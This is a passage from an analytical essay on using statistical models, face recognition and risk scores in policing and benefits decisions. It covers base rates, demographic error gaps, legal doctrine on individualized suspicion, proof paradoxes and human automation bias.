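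A model can lose its calibration when an agency moves it to a new population. Suppose that developers trained a fraud model on old files, half of which were fraudulent, and that it was well calibrated on those files. A score of 80% there means odds of 4 to 1, and since the odds started at 1 to 1, the features of the claim have a likelihood ratio of 4. The agency then runs the model on all new claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. The odds now start at 1 to 49, and multiplying by 4 gives a probability of about 8%. The caseworker's screen still shows 80%, unless somebody has corrected for the new base rate. (These figures are also invented.)

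A model that is calibrated on average can still overstate the risk for young claimants and understate it for old ones. And if 2% of claims are fraudulent, a model that gave every claim a score of 2% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find a fraud.

### Whose faces, and in what light

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people. The National Physical Laboratory's test found the clearest differences at a threshold of 40, which is laxer than police would normally use, and with the full list of 180,000 pictures. Black women set off a false alert on 10.2% of their walks past the cameras and white women on 0.2%. At 55 the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups and called the system equitable. But there were only seven false alerts at 55, which is weak evidence for or against a difference, and none of the three people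 who set them off was white. The gap probably persists at 55, though false alerts there are rare for everyone.

At threshold 50 with an 18,000-picture list, the laboratory's estimates imply a false alert for about one Black woman in 375, compared with one person in 1,900 overall. An alert about a Black woman would then be weaker evidence of a match, with only about a fifth of the strength of an average alert, though the estimate for Black women is very rough. The laboratory judged the system not equitable at this setting, partly because the rate for Black women exceeded the maximum of one in 1,000 suggested by the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police.

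Eight of London's ten false facial recognition alerts involved Black people. The Metropolitan Police said that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the share was 40%, and false alerts were equally likely for everyone, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people only about one time in 80. If it was half, this would happen about one time in 18. Ten alerts can therefore be quite informative, but only if the racial makeup of the crowd is also known.

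Family resemblance also causes errors that an average hides, so the false alert rate for a random stranger is a poor guide to the rate for a wanted man's brother. In February 2024 London's system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist, as the judges Holgate and Farbey record in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026).

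Lighting and camera position also matter. At threshold 55, the National Physical Laboratory measured detection rates ranging from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, a slightly wider range than the one between demographic groups. All the test days were bright and sunny. The researchers had photographed the volunteers for the watchlist on the same day and asked them not to look down at their phones as they walked towards the camera. A man looking down at his phone in the rain, whose custody photograph is five years old, is likely to be harder to detect.

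### Searching a photo database

The search that led to Angela Lipps was of a different type, in which an investigator submits one picture of an unknown culprit and gets back a ranked list of candidates. The true match may appear anywhere on the list, "if it appears at all", as the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) explains. The ACLU filed the brief in support of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false match.

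Suppose, again with invented figures, that the culprit's picture is in the database half the time, and that when it is there the software ranks it first in 90% of searches. A vendor could truthfully advertise this software as 90% accurate, but the top candidate is the culprit in 45% of all searches. In another 5% the culprit is further down the list, and in the remaining 50% every candidate is innocent.

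Better software would not help much. Even if it ranked the culprit first in 99.9% of the searches where his picture was in the database, the top candidate would still be right in only about 50% of all searches, because the database would not contain his picture in the other half. A larger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but it also contains more people who look like him. A threshold can help by letting the software return nothing when even the best candidate is a poor match.

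The best algorithms do perform at about that level on good photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found in 2019 that, with good portraits, the most accurate algorithms failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches of databases of 12 million people. In results from July 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a setting where one in 1,000 searches for people not in the database returned a false match, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). For NIST's August 2025 round, Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* reports that the American company ROC missed just under "0.001 percent" in a database of 1.6 million faces, which is probably a slip for 0.1%. In August 2026 the vendor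 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in NIST's test of searches on visa and border photographs, with over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry.

ID Tech Wire took the NEC result to mean that the system identified people correctly 99.85% of the time. That figure applies to people in the database. If only one search in 1,000 were for such a person, about half of the matches would be wrong.

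NIST tests algorithms, which are only one part of an investigation. In 2018 it listed what its search tests left out, including the accuracy of human examiners, live systems that involve a person, and people in video. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a study of demographic differences, covered 189 algorithms and 18.27 million photographs, all from official databases and none from video surveillance or social media. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, stresses in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the study named six suppliers whose search algorithms had no detectable demographic difference in false positives. This is a fair point against the idea that all face recognition is equally biased, but it reassures an officer only if her force uses one of those products on pictures of similar quality.

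Poor-quality images can make even a good algorithm's scores uninformative. NIST noted in 2019 that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one, so a human had to judge. A frame from a shop's security camera may well be worse than any of those images.

Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* cites documents in which the National Police Chiefs' Council said that British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from face searches of the national police database. But nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match.

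### Corroboration that repeats the match

A careful investigator treats the top candidate as a lead and looks for corroboration. Suppose she starts with the 45% probability from the invented search that the candidate is the culprit. She shows a witness six photographs, one of the candidate and five of other people, and the witness picks the candidate. If witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when his picture is there, and pick an innocent suspect 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 12. Multiplying the starting odds of 45 to 55 by 12 gives about 9.8 to 1, which raises the probability to 91%.

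However, the software chose this candidate because he looks like the person in the picture. Even if he is innocent, he strongly resembles the culprit, and a witness with an honest and accurate memory may well pick him. The ACLU's brief describes this problem in the Woodruff case, where police selected the other five photographs by hand. The brief argues that those photographs necessarily looked less like the suspect. Suppose that witnesses pick such a lookalike 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5, and the probability rises only from 45% to 55%. The size of the drop is invented, but some drop is to be expected whenever the software and the witness are both responding to the same face.

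Multiplying the two likelihood ratios wrongly treats the pieces of evidence as independent. An officer makes the same mistake if she compares the two photographs herself and counts the resemblance as separate evidence. The Fargo detective reportedly cited Lipps's facial features, but the search had selected her because of them, so their similarity to the suspect's added little. Her build, which he also cited, might have added something if he had a reliable record of the suspect's build.

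Useful corroboration comes from a source that has nothing to do with the person's appearance, such as a fingerprint, a phone's location or a bank statement. It must also be able to count against the candidate. Suppose the investigator has wrongly put the probability that the candidate is the culprit at 91%, and then finds bank records that place the candidate in another state on the day of the crime. If those records are 100 times more likely for an innocent person than for the culprit, the probability falls to 9%.

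## Whether a model's output can justify suspicion

In *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, Berman (2020) imagines a police officer who stops a car for rolling through a stoplight and looks up its number plate. Her screen shows a prediction that the car is carrying drugs, from a model that is right 80% of the time. She opens the boot and finds drugs. In the United States, opening the boot requires probable cause, and Berman argues that the prediction did not provide it. Commentators generally put probable cause somewhere below "more likely than not", a threshold the prediction would meet if 80% means that four out of five of the model's alerts are right. But in Berman's view, suspicion needs more than a reasonably accurate basis, and no level of statistical likelihood is sufficient.

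### Facts about a group

American courts require suspicion to be about the particular person. Berman explains that even if the police know that nine out of ten men on one block sell drugs, they may not search any one of them on that basis alone. They need something about him, such as an informant's tip or a furtive movement. Berman thinks a driver whose car is searched because of a model's output is in the same position. According to the model, cars with certain features often carry drugs, and his car has those features. If he asks why the officer searched his car and not another, the officer can only tell him which group it belongs to.

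Oswald has made a similar argument about English law. She argues that a risk score cannot supply reasonable grounds for suspicion, because it compares a person with other people in the past and so falls under Code A's ban on generalisations about which groups commit crime. This may read too much into the code, which also lets officers act on reliable intelligence that members of a gang habitually carry knives and wear distinctive clothing. That too is a generalisation about a group, and an officer can apply it to a stranger.

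Kotsoglou and Oswald extend the objection to face recognition. They consider a stop based only on a match unlawful, because the output is probabilistic and therefore general, however objective it looks. They are also wary of the claim, common in forensic science, that a trace belongs to only one individual, which a similarity score cannot establish.

Two of Berman's other arguments do not depend on where the line between groups and individuals falls. First, a driver whom an officer accuses of a furtive movement can explain that he was reaching for his glasses, but he cannot explain away a correlation, especially if neither he nor the officer knows which features produced the score. Second, equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. Berman cites a comparison of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart across three American credit bureaus.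 If drug prediction is anything like credit scoring, the police might not have opened the driver's boot had they bought a different product.

### Every clue is a generalisation

The usual reply is that no evidence is purely about one person. Berman explains this reply fairly, and her main example comes from the law professor Frederick Schauer. A town bans pit bulls because the breed is more aggressive than others. An owner complains that his dog is gentle and that the town should ban only dogs that have bitten someone. But dogs that have bitten someone are also a group, and some of them were defending their owners and will never bite again. Schauer argues that however closely a rule describes a dog, it is still a generalisation, so people should worry about whether it is accurate. Similarly, an officer who smells marijuana outside a student's door infers that there is marijuana in the room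 because that smell usually means there is.

Officers' own generalisations can be very poor. In a 1989 dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall listed signs of drug smuggling that American courts had accepted, including being the first passenger off a plane, being the last off, and getting off in the middle. Better evidence comes from *Precinct or Prejudice?* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016), which studied stops in New York for suspected illegal weapons. It used the information officers recorded to estimate the chance of finding a weapon in each stop. In more than 40% of the stops, the chance was below 1%. Making only the 6% of stops with the highest estimated chances would have recovered most of the weapons.

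This is a strong argument for using statistics to rule out stops, but a weaker one for letting a model start them, because the researchers' model was applied to people whom officers had already picked out and used some of what those officers had seen.

Some scholars would go further and define suspicion by its success rate. Jane Bambauer imagines a reliable study finding illegal drugs in 60% of the dormitory rooms at Harvard. She would treat a search of any room as sufficiently individualised if the benefit of a 60% hit rate outweighed the "hassle" to the innocent 40%. Bernard Harcourt and Tracey Meares suggest that police should choose at random among everyone who meets the probability threshold, which would at least stop them from choosing by prejudice. Berman accepts that the prejudice is real but doubts that a numerical threshold would restrain the police. She argues that with enough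 data they could find grounds to suspect almost everybody of something, and would then choose whom to stop much as they do now.

### Software as a drug dog

American courts already accept alerts from drug-detection dogs, even though a dog cannot explain its alert. In June 2006 a Florida sheriff's officer, William Wheetley, stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired licence plate and walked his dog, Aldo, around it. Aldo alerted at the driver's door. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he did find 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. He later stopped Harris again, Aldo alerted again, and the search turned up nothing of interest.

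Florida's highest court held that a dog's alert could not establish probable cause unless the state produced records of the dog's hits and misses in the field. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed it. In *Florida v. Harris*, Justice Kagan (2013) wrote that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after controlled tests, a court can presume that the dog's alert provides probable cause. The defendant can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the tests were too easy or that the handler cued the dog.

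Kagan preferred controlled tests because field records are misleading. If a dog misses drugs in a car, nobody searches the car or learns of the mistake. If the dog alerts to a car and the officer finds nothing, it may have correctly smelled drugs that were there an hour earlier. In a test, the examiners know where the drugs are.

A face recognition system could meet this standard fairly easily, since testers can send known people past its cameras. A defendant could still reasonably question the alert, because Kagan noted that a dog's alert may be worth less if the dog was working in unfamiliar conditions. Similarly, a force that relied on a test in bright sunshine might have to defend an alert from a wet November evening. The force would also need to have used the same threshold as the testers.

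A model that predicts crime seems much less likely to qualify. An examiner can test a dog by hiding heroin in a car, but cannot stage future crimes to test a model. Developers have to check the model against records of the people whom police or investigators caught, and those records have the faults that Kagan found in field records. Berman also distinguishes predictive models from dogs, DNA tests and radar guns, which are used to answer a question of fact, such as whether drugs are present. A model that predicts crime is also used to judge whether a set of facts adds up to suspicion, which is the officer's job and then the court's.

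Michael Rich (2016) argues in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* that an officer could count a prediction as one factor but should not treat it as decisive, because suspicion depends on all the circumstances and a model has only those in its data. For example, a model might flag a man who has visited three pharmacies in one afternoon as a probable buyer of ingredients for methamphetamine. The officer can see that he is holding a crying baby and a prescription, which are not in the model's data.

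Rich's rule is sensible, but it leaves open how much evidence an officer needs besides the prediction. If an 80% prediction plus a nervous look is enough, the prediction is nearly enough by itself, since many innocent people look nervous when the police stop them.

### Scanners for hidden knives

In April 2025 the British government told the House of Lords that it was working with industry on technology to detect concealed knives from a distance. One type of scanner uses radio waves that pass through clothing and reflect off the body and any hard object next to it. A model scores how closely the reflections resemble those from known weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether an alert from such a scanner would give an officer reasonable grounds for a search.

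Part of the case against is the familiar objection that "80% similar to the knives in the training data" is a statistic and not a fact about this man, which is weak here because the reflections came from something under his jacket. If he had left it at home, the scanner would have had nothing to detect.

Reliability is a bigger problem. In October 2025 a detection system at a school in Baltimore mistook a teenager's packet of crisps for a gun. At a school in Utica, New York, a scanner missed a hunting knife that a student then used to stab another student. People who wear insulin pumps or artificial limbs could set off alerts repeatedly. Code A also requires the officer to tell people the grounds for a search, and they would learn very little from being told only that the system had flagged them.

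A separate difficulty is that if the scan is itself a search, the police have searched everyone in the street before suspecting anyone. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act does not define a search. In *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010), however, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the government's argument that a superficial search of outer clothing and pockets did not interfere with private life. It would be awkward for the police to argue that a scan reveals enough about a man's pockets to justify searching them by hand, but too little to count as a search itself.

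One option is to allow scanners only where officers can already search without suspicion. Section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets a force authorise such searches in a particular area, initially for up to 24 hours, if it expects serious violence. Giving every patrol officer a scanner to carry would go far beyond that power.

### The gatecrashers

Philosophers were arguing about bare statistics long before machine learning. The best-known example comes from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but the organisers sold only 499 tickets, so 501 spectators got in without paying. The organisers pick one spectator and sue him for the price of a ticket. Nobody saw how he came in, and there are no ticket stubs.

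Suppose a thousand people watch an event, but only 499 bought tickets and the rest climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for not paying, with no other evidence against him. There is a 50.1% chance that he did not pay, and a civil court requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Most people still think the organisers should lose. If they could win against him, they could win against each of the thousand spectators in turn, including the 499 who bought tickets. Raising the probability does not help much. If the organisers had sold only ten tickets, the chance that he did not pay would be 99%, but there would still be nothing to connect him with climbing the fence.

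In a second example, a blue bus forces a driver off the road and does not stop. If the only other evidence is that the Blue Bus Company owns 80% of the blue buses in town, an American court would probably not let the case go to a jury. It would allow the case to proceed if a witness who is right 80% of the time had recognised the bus as one of the company's. Philosophers call this difference in treatment the proof paradox, because the chance of error may be the same in both cases.

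Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the difference between the witness's testimony and the market-share evidence is causal. If the witness is right, the company's bus caused her to see what she saw. The accident did not cause the company to own 80% of the buses, and the company's market share did not cause the accident in any way that would identify the bus. On this account, evidence about an individual must have a suitable causal connection with the fact it is meant to prove.

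Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, ask whether the evidence would have been different if the claim had been false. If another company's bus had hit the car, the witness would probably have described it differently, so her evidence is sensitive to the truth. The market share would still have been 80%, so it is not sensitive. They think courts should value sensitivity because of its connection to incentives, not for its own sake. If a court decides cases by counting tickets, someone standing outside the rodeo has little reason to buy one, because it would hardly change his chance of losing in court.

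Sarah Moss, in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), argues that legal proof requires knowledge, which can include knowledge of how probable something is. Someone who has only the ticket count lacks the required knowledge, because they cannot rule out the obvious possibility that this spectator is one of the 499 who paid. Berman relies on a related idea from Martin Smith. If the witness is wrong, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or missing glasses. An error based on market share needs no such explanation, because one blue bus in five belongs to another company.

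Probabilists, who think that a standard of proof is a degree of probability, have several replies. David Kaye (1979), in *The Paradox of the Gatecrasher and Other Stories*, pointed out that missing evidence is informative. Organisers who cannot produce a single witness or ticket stub may have a poor case against this spectator, so the chance that he cheated may be below 50.1%. A blunter reply is to accept the conclusion, because a court that prefers a witness who is right 70% of the time to a statistic that is right 90% of the time will make more mistakes, some of which will harm innocent people.

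Probabilists can also question the intuition. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a witness had identified the taxi in a hit-and-run as blue, that such witnesses are right 80% of the time, and that 85% of the city's taxis are green. The probability that the taxi was blue is 41%, but people typically answered 80%, ignoring the share of green taxis. When the researchers said instead that green taxis were involved in 85% of accidents, people came much closer to 41%. The arithmetic was the same, but people could now infer that green taxis had worse drivers. Berman takes this as evidence that legal reasoning depends on explanations, but it could equally be evidence that people misjudge statistics when no explanation comes with them.

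These examples are all about verdicts, and the paradox has less force against a stop, because an officer who already knew that a man was carrying a knife would not need to investigate. The inference in *Pringle*, the case of the three men and the cocaine, is fairly close to the gatecrasher inference, except that the men were probably working together. But the argument from incentives applies to stops at least as well as to verdicts. If the police stop every man on a block because most of them sell drugs, a man there gains very little protection from the police by not selling them.

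### A face match and a risk score

The philosophical accounts suggest that model outputs differ in how well they can justify suspicion, although critics often treat them alike because all are probabilistic. Suppose that a camera alerts an officer to a man who resembles someone on a watchlist. If the alert is right, the wanted man's face caused it, which satisfies Thomson's test. The alert is also sensitive, because the system would almost certainly not have issued it if he had been another passer-by. If the alert is wrong, the error often has an explanation, such as the man having a brother on the watchlist. Moss's test is harder to meet because the officer cannot rule out a lookalike from the alert alone, but she may be able to do so by asking the man who he is.

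Searching a photo database for an unknown culprit gives weaker grounds for suspicion, because the search can return a top candidate even when the culprit is not in the database. An officer who would have sought a warrant for whoever ranked first is relying on a method that could have led to the same decision about an innocent person.

Suppose a benefits claimant has a fraud score of 80%, based on his age, a recent change of address and a jump in income. A score of this kind fails every one of the tests. Fraud did not cause his age, and he could have all three features without committing fraud. He would have received the same score if he were honest, so the score cannot rule out that he is. If he does turn out to be honest, he is one of the 20% of claimants with that score who have not committed fraud.

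Many fraud models also use facts that fraud can cause and that most honest claimants do not produce. For example, five claimants with different names may have given the same bank account number, or a man may have declared one income to the benefits agency and another to the tax office. A fraud score may therefore combine real traces of an offence with background facts about the sort of person who commits it, and a caseworker who sees only "80%" cannot tell how much of the score comes from each. If the screen showed her the shared bank account, she would have a reason she could put to the claimant, and he could answer it.

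Predictions of future crime raise a further problem, because a crime that has not happened cannot have caused anything. A human officer can instead observe the effects of a plan to commit one. The men whom the detective watched in *Terry* had not robbed the shop, but if he was right about them, they kept walking past its window because they planned to rob it. A score based on a man's age and past arrests does not detect such a plan.

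### Misread plates and gunshots

The courts have mostly dealt with machines simpler than machine-learning models. In March 2009 a San Francisco police camera misread the number plate of Denise Green, a city worker, and flagged her car as stolen. Her car was a burgundy Lexus and the stolen vehicle was a grey truck, according to ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco*. As many as six officers took part in the stop. They held her at gunpoint, handcuffed her and made her kneel. Midpage's case summary *Denise Green v. City & County of San Francisco* (2014) says that they detained her for up to 20 minutes and had not checked the plate by eye or with their dispatcher before stopping her.

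The trial judge ruled for the city without a trial. In 2014 a federal appeals court reversed that ruling because a jury could find that the officers had lacked reasonable suspicion. The court left that question to a jury, so it did not go quite as far as the digital rights group EFF, which took the decision to mean that an alert without human verification is not enough to pull someone over. Willamette Law Online's *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014) concludes only that an officer who does not verify the plate may be making an unlawful stop. The ease of the check counts against the officers, because one look at the car would have shown that it was not a truck.

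Even a correct plate reading identifies only the car. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy looked up a truck's plate, learned that the owner's driving licence had been revoked, and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The Supreme Court upheld the stop by eight votes to one, reasoning that it is common sense that people usually drive their own vehicles. The Court relied on a generalisation about owners, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that generalisations can never be enough for suspicion. The majority added that other facts could dispel the suspicion. For example, the deputy would have had no grounds for the stop if he had known that the owner was in his sixties and had seen that the driver was a woman in her twenties.

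With gunshot detectors, the officer must supply more of the grounds for suspicion. Cities place microphones on buildings and lamp posts, and software such as ShotSpotter uses the sounds to estimate where someone fired a gun. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), an officer in Peoria, Illinois, was driving towards the site of an alert before dawn when he met a car coming the other way. He stopped it and found that a passenger, Terrill Rickmon, had a gunshot wound. The car also contained a handgun, which Rickmon was barred from having because of his criminal record.

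A federal appeals court upheld the stop by two votes to one. The majority compared the alert to an anonymous tip and doubted that a single alert would be enough to justify a stop. It relied on the accompanying emergency calls, the empty streets, and how soon after the shooting and how close to it the officer had met the car. Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented because she thought the officer had nothing to connect this particular car with the shots.

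The Wisconsin Supreme Court had an easier case in *State v. Nimmer* (2022). Officers in Milwaukee reached the site of an alert within about a minute and saw only one person there, Avan Nimmer. He sped up when he noticed them, turned his left side away from them and reached towards it. The court held that the officers had reasonable suspicion.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined about 50,000 alerts and found that officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after only 9% of them. The other 91% were not necessarily false, since people who fire guns tend to leave, and Kagan's warning about field records applies here too. But the report also found that some officers had drawn much broader conclusions from the alerts. They had justified stops or searches partly by the number of past alerts in the neighbourhood, and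 so suspected people because of where they were, without tying the alerts to a particular shooting.

The corroboration that courts look for therefore depends on what the machine's output leaves out. A tested dog's alert can be enough, because it indicates drugs in the car that the officer wants to search. A plate reader identifies a car but sometimes misreads the plate, so the officer should look at the plate herself. A gunshot detector registers an event but doesn't identify a suspect, so the officer has to connect someone with it. A live face match is most like a plate reading, so the officer has to check that it has identified the right person. A risk score picks out a suspect but no event, so confirming his identity isn't enough. The officer needs some sign that he has committed a crime or is about to.

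## How people decide when a model advises them

An officer who receives a score or a match should weigh it against everything else she knows. To test whether people can do this, researchers give them advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow it. In recent experiments, people followed bad advice too often and good advice too rarely, and sometimes the same people made both mistakes.

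One experiment came close to the work of a benefits office. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps. They work for nonprofits that help people apply, so they do not decide claims, but they averaged four years' experience, and the questions covered mistakes that government officials make. A control group of 31 got 49% of the answers right without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot was right 53% of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others.

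On average, the suggestions helped. Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which made at most two mistakes, scored 76%. But wrong suggestions lowered accuracy sharply, especially on easy questions, which the control group got right about 75% of the time. On those questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Across all questions with wrong suggestions, caseworkers who saw them scored about what they would have by guessing at random.

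Caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On hard questions, those with a perfect chatbot scored 65%, when they could have scored 100% by agreeing with it every time. They could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, as the correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality. A caseworker who accepts 70% of the suggestions from any chatbot will follow a bad one too often and a good one not often enough.

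### Automation bias

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation long before it became a concern with chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it, in which people act on a system's wrong advice or overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The second is likely to be harder to detect. Somebody will probably notice eventually if an officer arrests the wrong man after a false match, but a fraudulent claim that a caseworker only skimmed because the model gave it a low risk score will quite likely never be discovered.

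People leave a model's mistakes uncorrected partly because correcting them takes effort. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and those who already had a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. An agency adds extra effort of this kind when it makes officers fill in a form to reject a recommendation but lets them accept it with one click.

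The size of the effect depends on who takes part. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public on an identification task. On easy items where the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern in earlier work. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by hurrying. Evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their own jobs.

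Figures from online volunteers should not be applied directly to police officers. But experience does not necessarily solve the problem. The Los Angeles caseworkers were doing something close to their own job, and their years of experience made little difference to their scores.

It is doubtful that people trust machines more than they trust other people, although the name "automation bias" also suggests that they do. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants saw a prediction, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, including in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants.

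An officer who defers to a model may be doing what she would do with a confident memo from a colleague. The consequences can still be worse, because she can ask a colleague how he knows, and his mistake usually affects one file, while a model can make the same mistake in thousands.

### Anchoring on the model's answer

When people see a number before making their own estimate, they tend to start from it and adjust too little. Psychologists call this anchoring. A caseworker who sees a fraud score of 80% and then finds an innocent explanation in the file might lower her estimate to 60%. If she had read the file first, she might never have gone above 20%. Because she read the whole file, she may sincerely believe that the 60% is her own judgment.

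An experiment published by John Howard and colleagues in 2020 shows how advice can influence people's judgments without any loss of attention. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers also saw an earlier decision, labelled "same" or "different", which they believed came from a computer or another person. Volunteers who saw labels distinguished matching pairs from mismatched ones as well as those who didn't. But the label changed how much resemblance they required to call a pair a match, and shifted their ratings by a full step on the response scale. It made no difference whether they thought the label came from a human or a machine.

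An officer whose screen shows "match" will probably accept a weaker resemblance between the two photographs than she would have otherwise. This makes her own comparison even less useful as corroboration of the face search.

Language models influence people in a similar way. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people made a first guess and then moved it towards a model's answer. They moved it less when the answer was wrong, so they had some ability to recognise wrong answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw arguments as well as the model's answer did better when the model was wrong than people who saw only the answer.

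Giving reasons for advice can also mislead people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers, but also to change 23 right answers to wrong ones.

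The physicians also rated whether the sources supported the model's answer. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the causation could partly run the other way, because a doctor who was already wavering may have read the sources more generously. The finding still matters for officers, because a drafted report with footnotes looks like what a careful reviewer should want. The experiment used an open-weight model from 2025. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but that would not help a reader spot the remaining ones.

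### Following the advice that fits a stereotype

In selective adherence, an officer follows the model when it confirms what she already believed about a group and overrides it when it does not. Her decisions will therefore treat two groups unequally even if the model treats them equally, whereas automation bias would affect everyone alike.

In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more inclined to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment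 had no civil servants from before the scandal to compare them with.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied real decisions in Virginia, which in 2003 gave judges a risk score to help them find low-risk offenders whom they could keep out of prison. They examined when judges departed from the score's recommendations. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that a defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted departures towards more lenient sentences. Race also predicted departures, but these led to longer sentences for Black defendants.

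Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that Virginia did not require judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so this pattern appeared only when economists analysed the sentences in bulk. An officer may not know that she is departing from a score in one direction for one group.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen found something similar in a 2019 experiment. They asked 554 people, recruited online, to predict how criminal defendants would behave before trial. People who saw a risk score made better predictions than people who did not, though they would have done better by copying the score. The score reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants. However, it influenced predictions differently by race, and for high-risk defendants the difference disadvantaged those who were Black. This is weaker evidence than Virginia's sentences because the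 participants had no legal training and nothing at stake.

### Errors too rare to notice

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as an airport screener searches bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An officer who reviews the output of a good model is also looking for something rare, because the model seldom makes mistakes. In London, only about ten of some 970 live face recognition alerts in a year were wrong.

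The mistakes that a good system makes are also harder to see. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 untrained volunteers on pairs of good, passport-style photographs. Each volunteer saw nine pairs of different people whom one of four commercial algorithms had scored as very similar, and three pairs that showed the same person. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that the algorithm would make only at a lax setting, where it wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. They accepted 21% of those it would make even at a strict setting, where it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million, so a strict threshold removes the false matches that are easier to spot and leaves the harder ones.

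The public is still much safer when police use a strict threshold, although the reviewer then deserves less of the credit. Suppose that a system compares a million pairs of strangers. If it falsely matches one pair in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 9% of them let through about 90. If it falsely matches one pair in 100,000, it produces ten, and reviewers who accept 21% let through about two. The choice of product also matters, since the volunteers' error rates varied nearly twofold among algorithms of similar accuracy.

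An officer would probably do worse than these volunteers. The volunteers did not see the machine's verdict, and in the earlier experiment by Howard and colleagues, seeing a verdict made people more likely to agree with it. Three-quarters of the volunteers' pairs were mismatches, which gave them reason to be suspicious and, as Edakoth and colleagues acknowledge, may have encouraged them to answer "different". The street photograph on an officer's handset is also likely to be worse than a passport picture.

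When false alerts are rare, even an attentive officer can be wrong most of the time when she rejects an alert. Suppose an officer in London is good at comparing faces. She recognises 80% of false alerts as false and wrongly rejects only 5% of correct ones (both figures are invented). In a year with 972 alerts, ten of them false, she would reject eight of the false alerts and about 48 of the 962 correct ones. She would therefore be right in only about one in seven of her rejections.

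If the officer kept count of how often her doubts proved right, she would learn to distrust them, with some reason. Her doubt is a poor reason to reject the alert, but she should still ask the man who he is before arresting him. When she has doubts, the chance that he is the wrong man is one in seven, far higher than the usual one in a hundred.

### The incentive to defer

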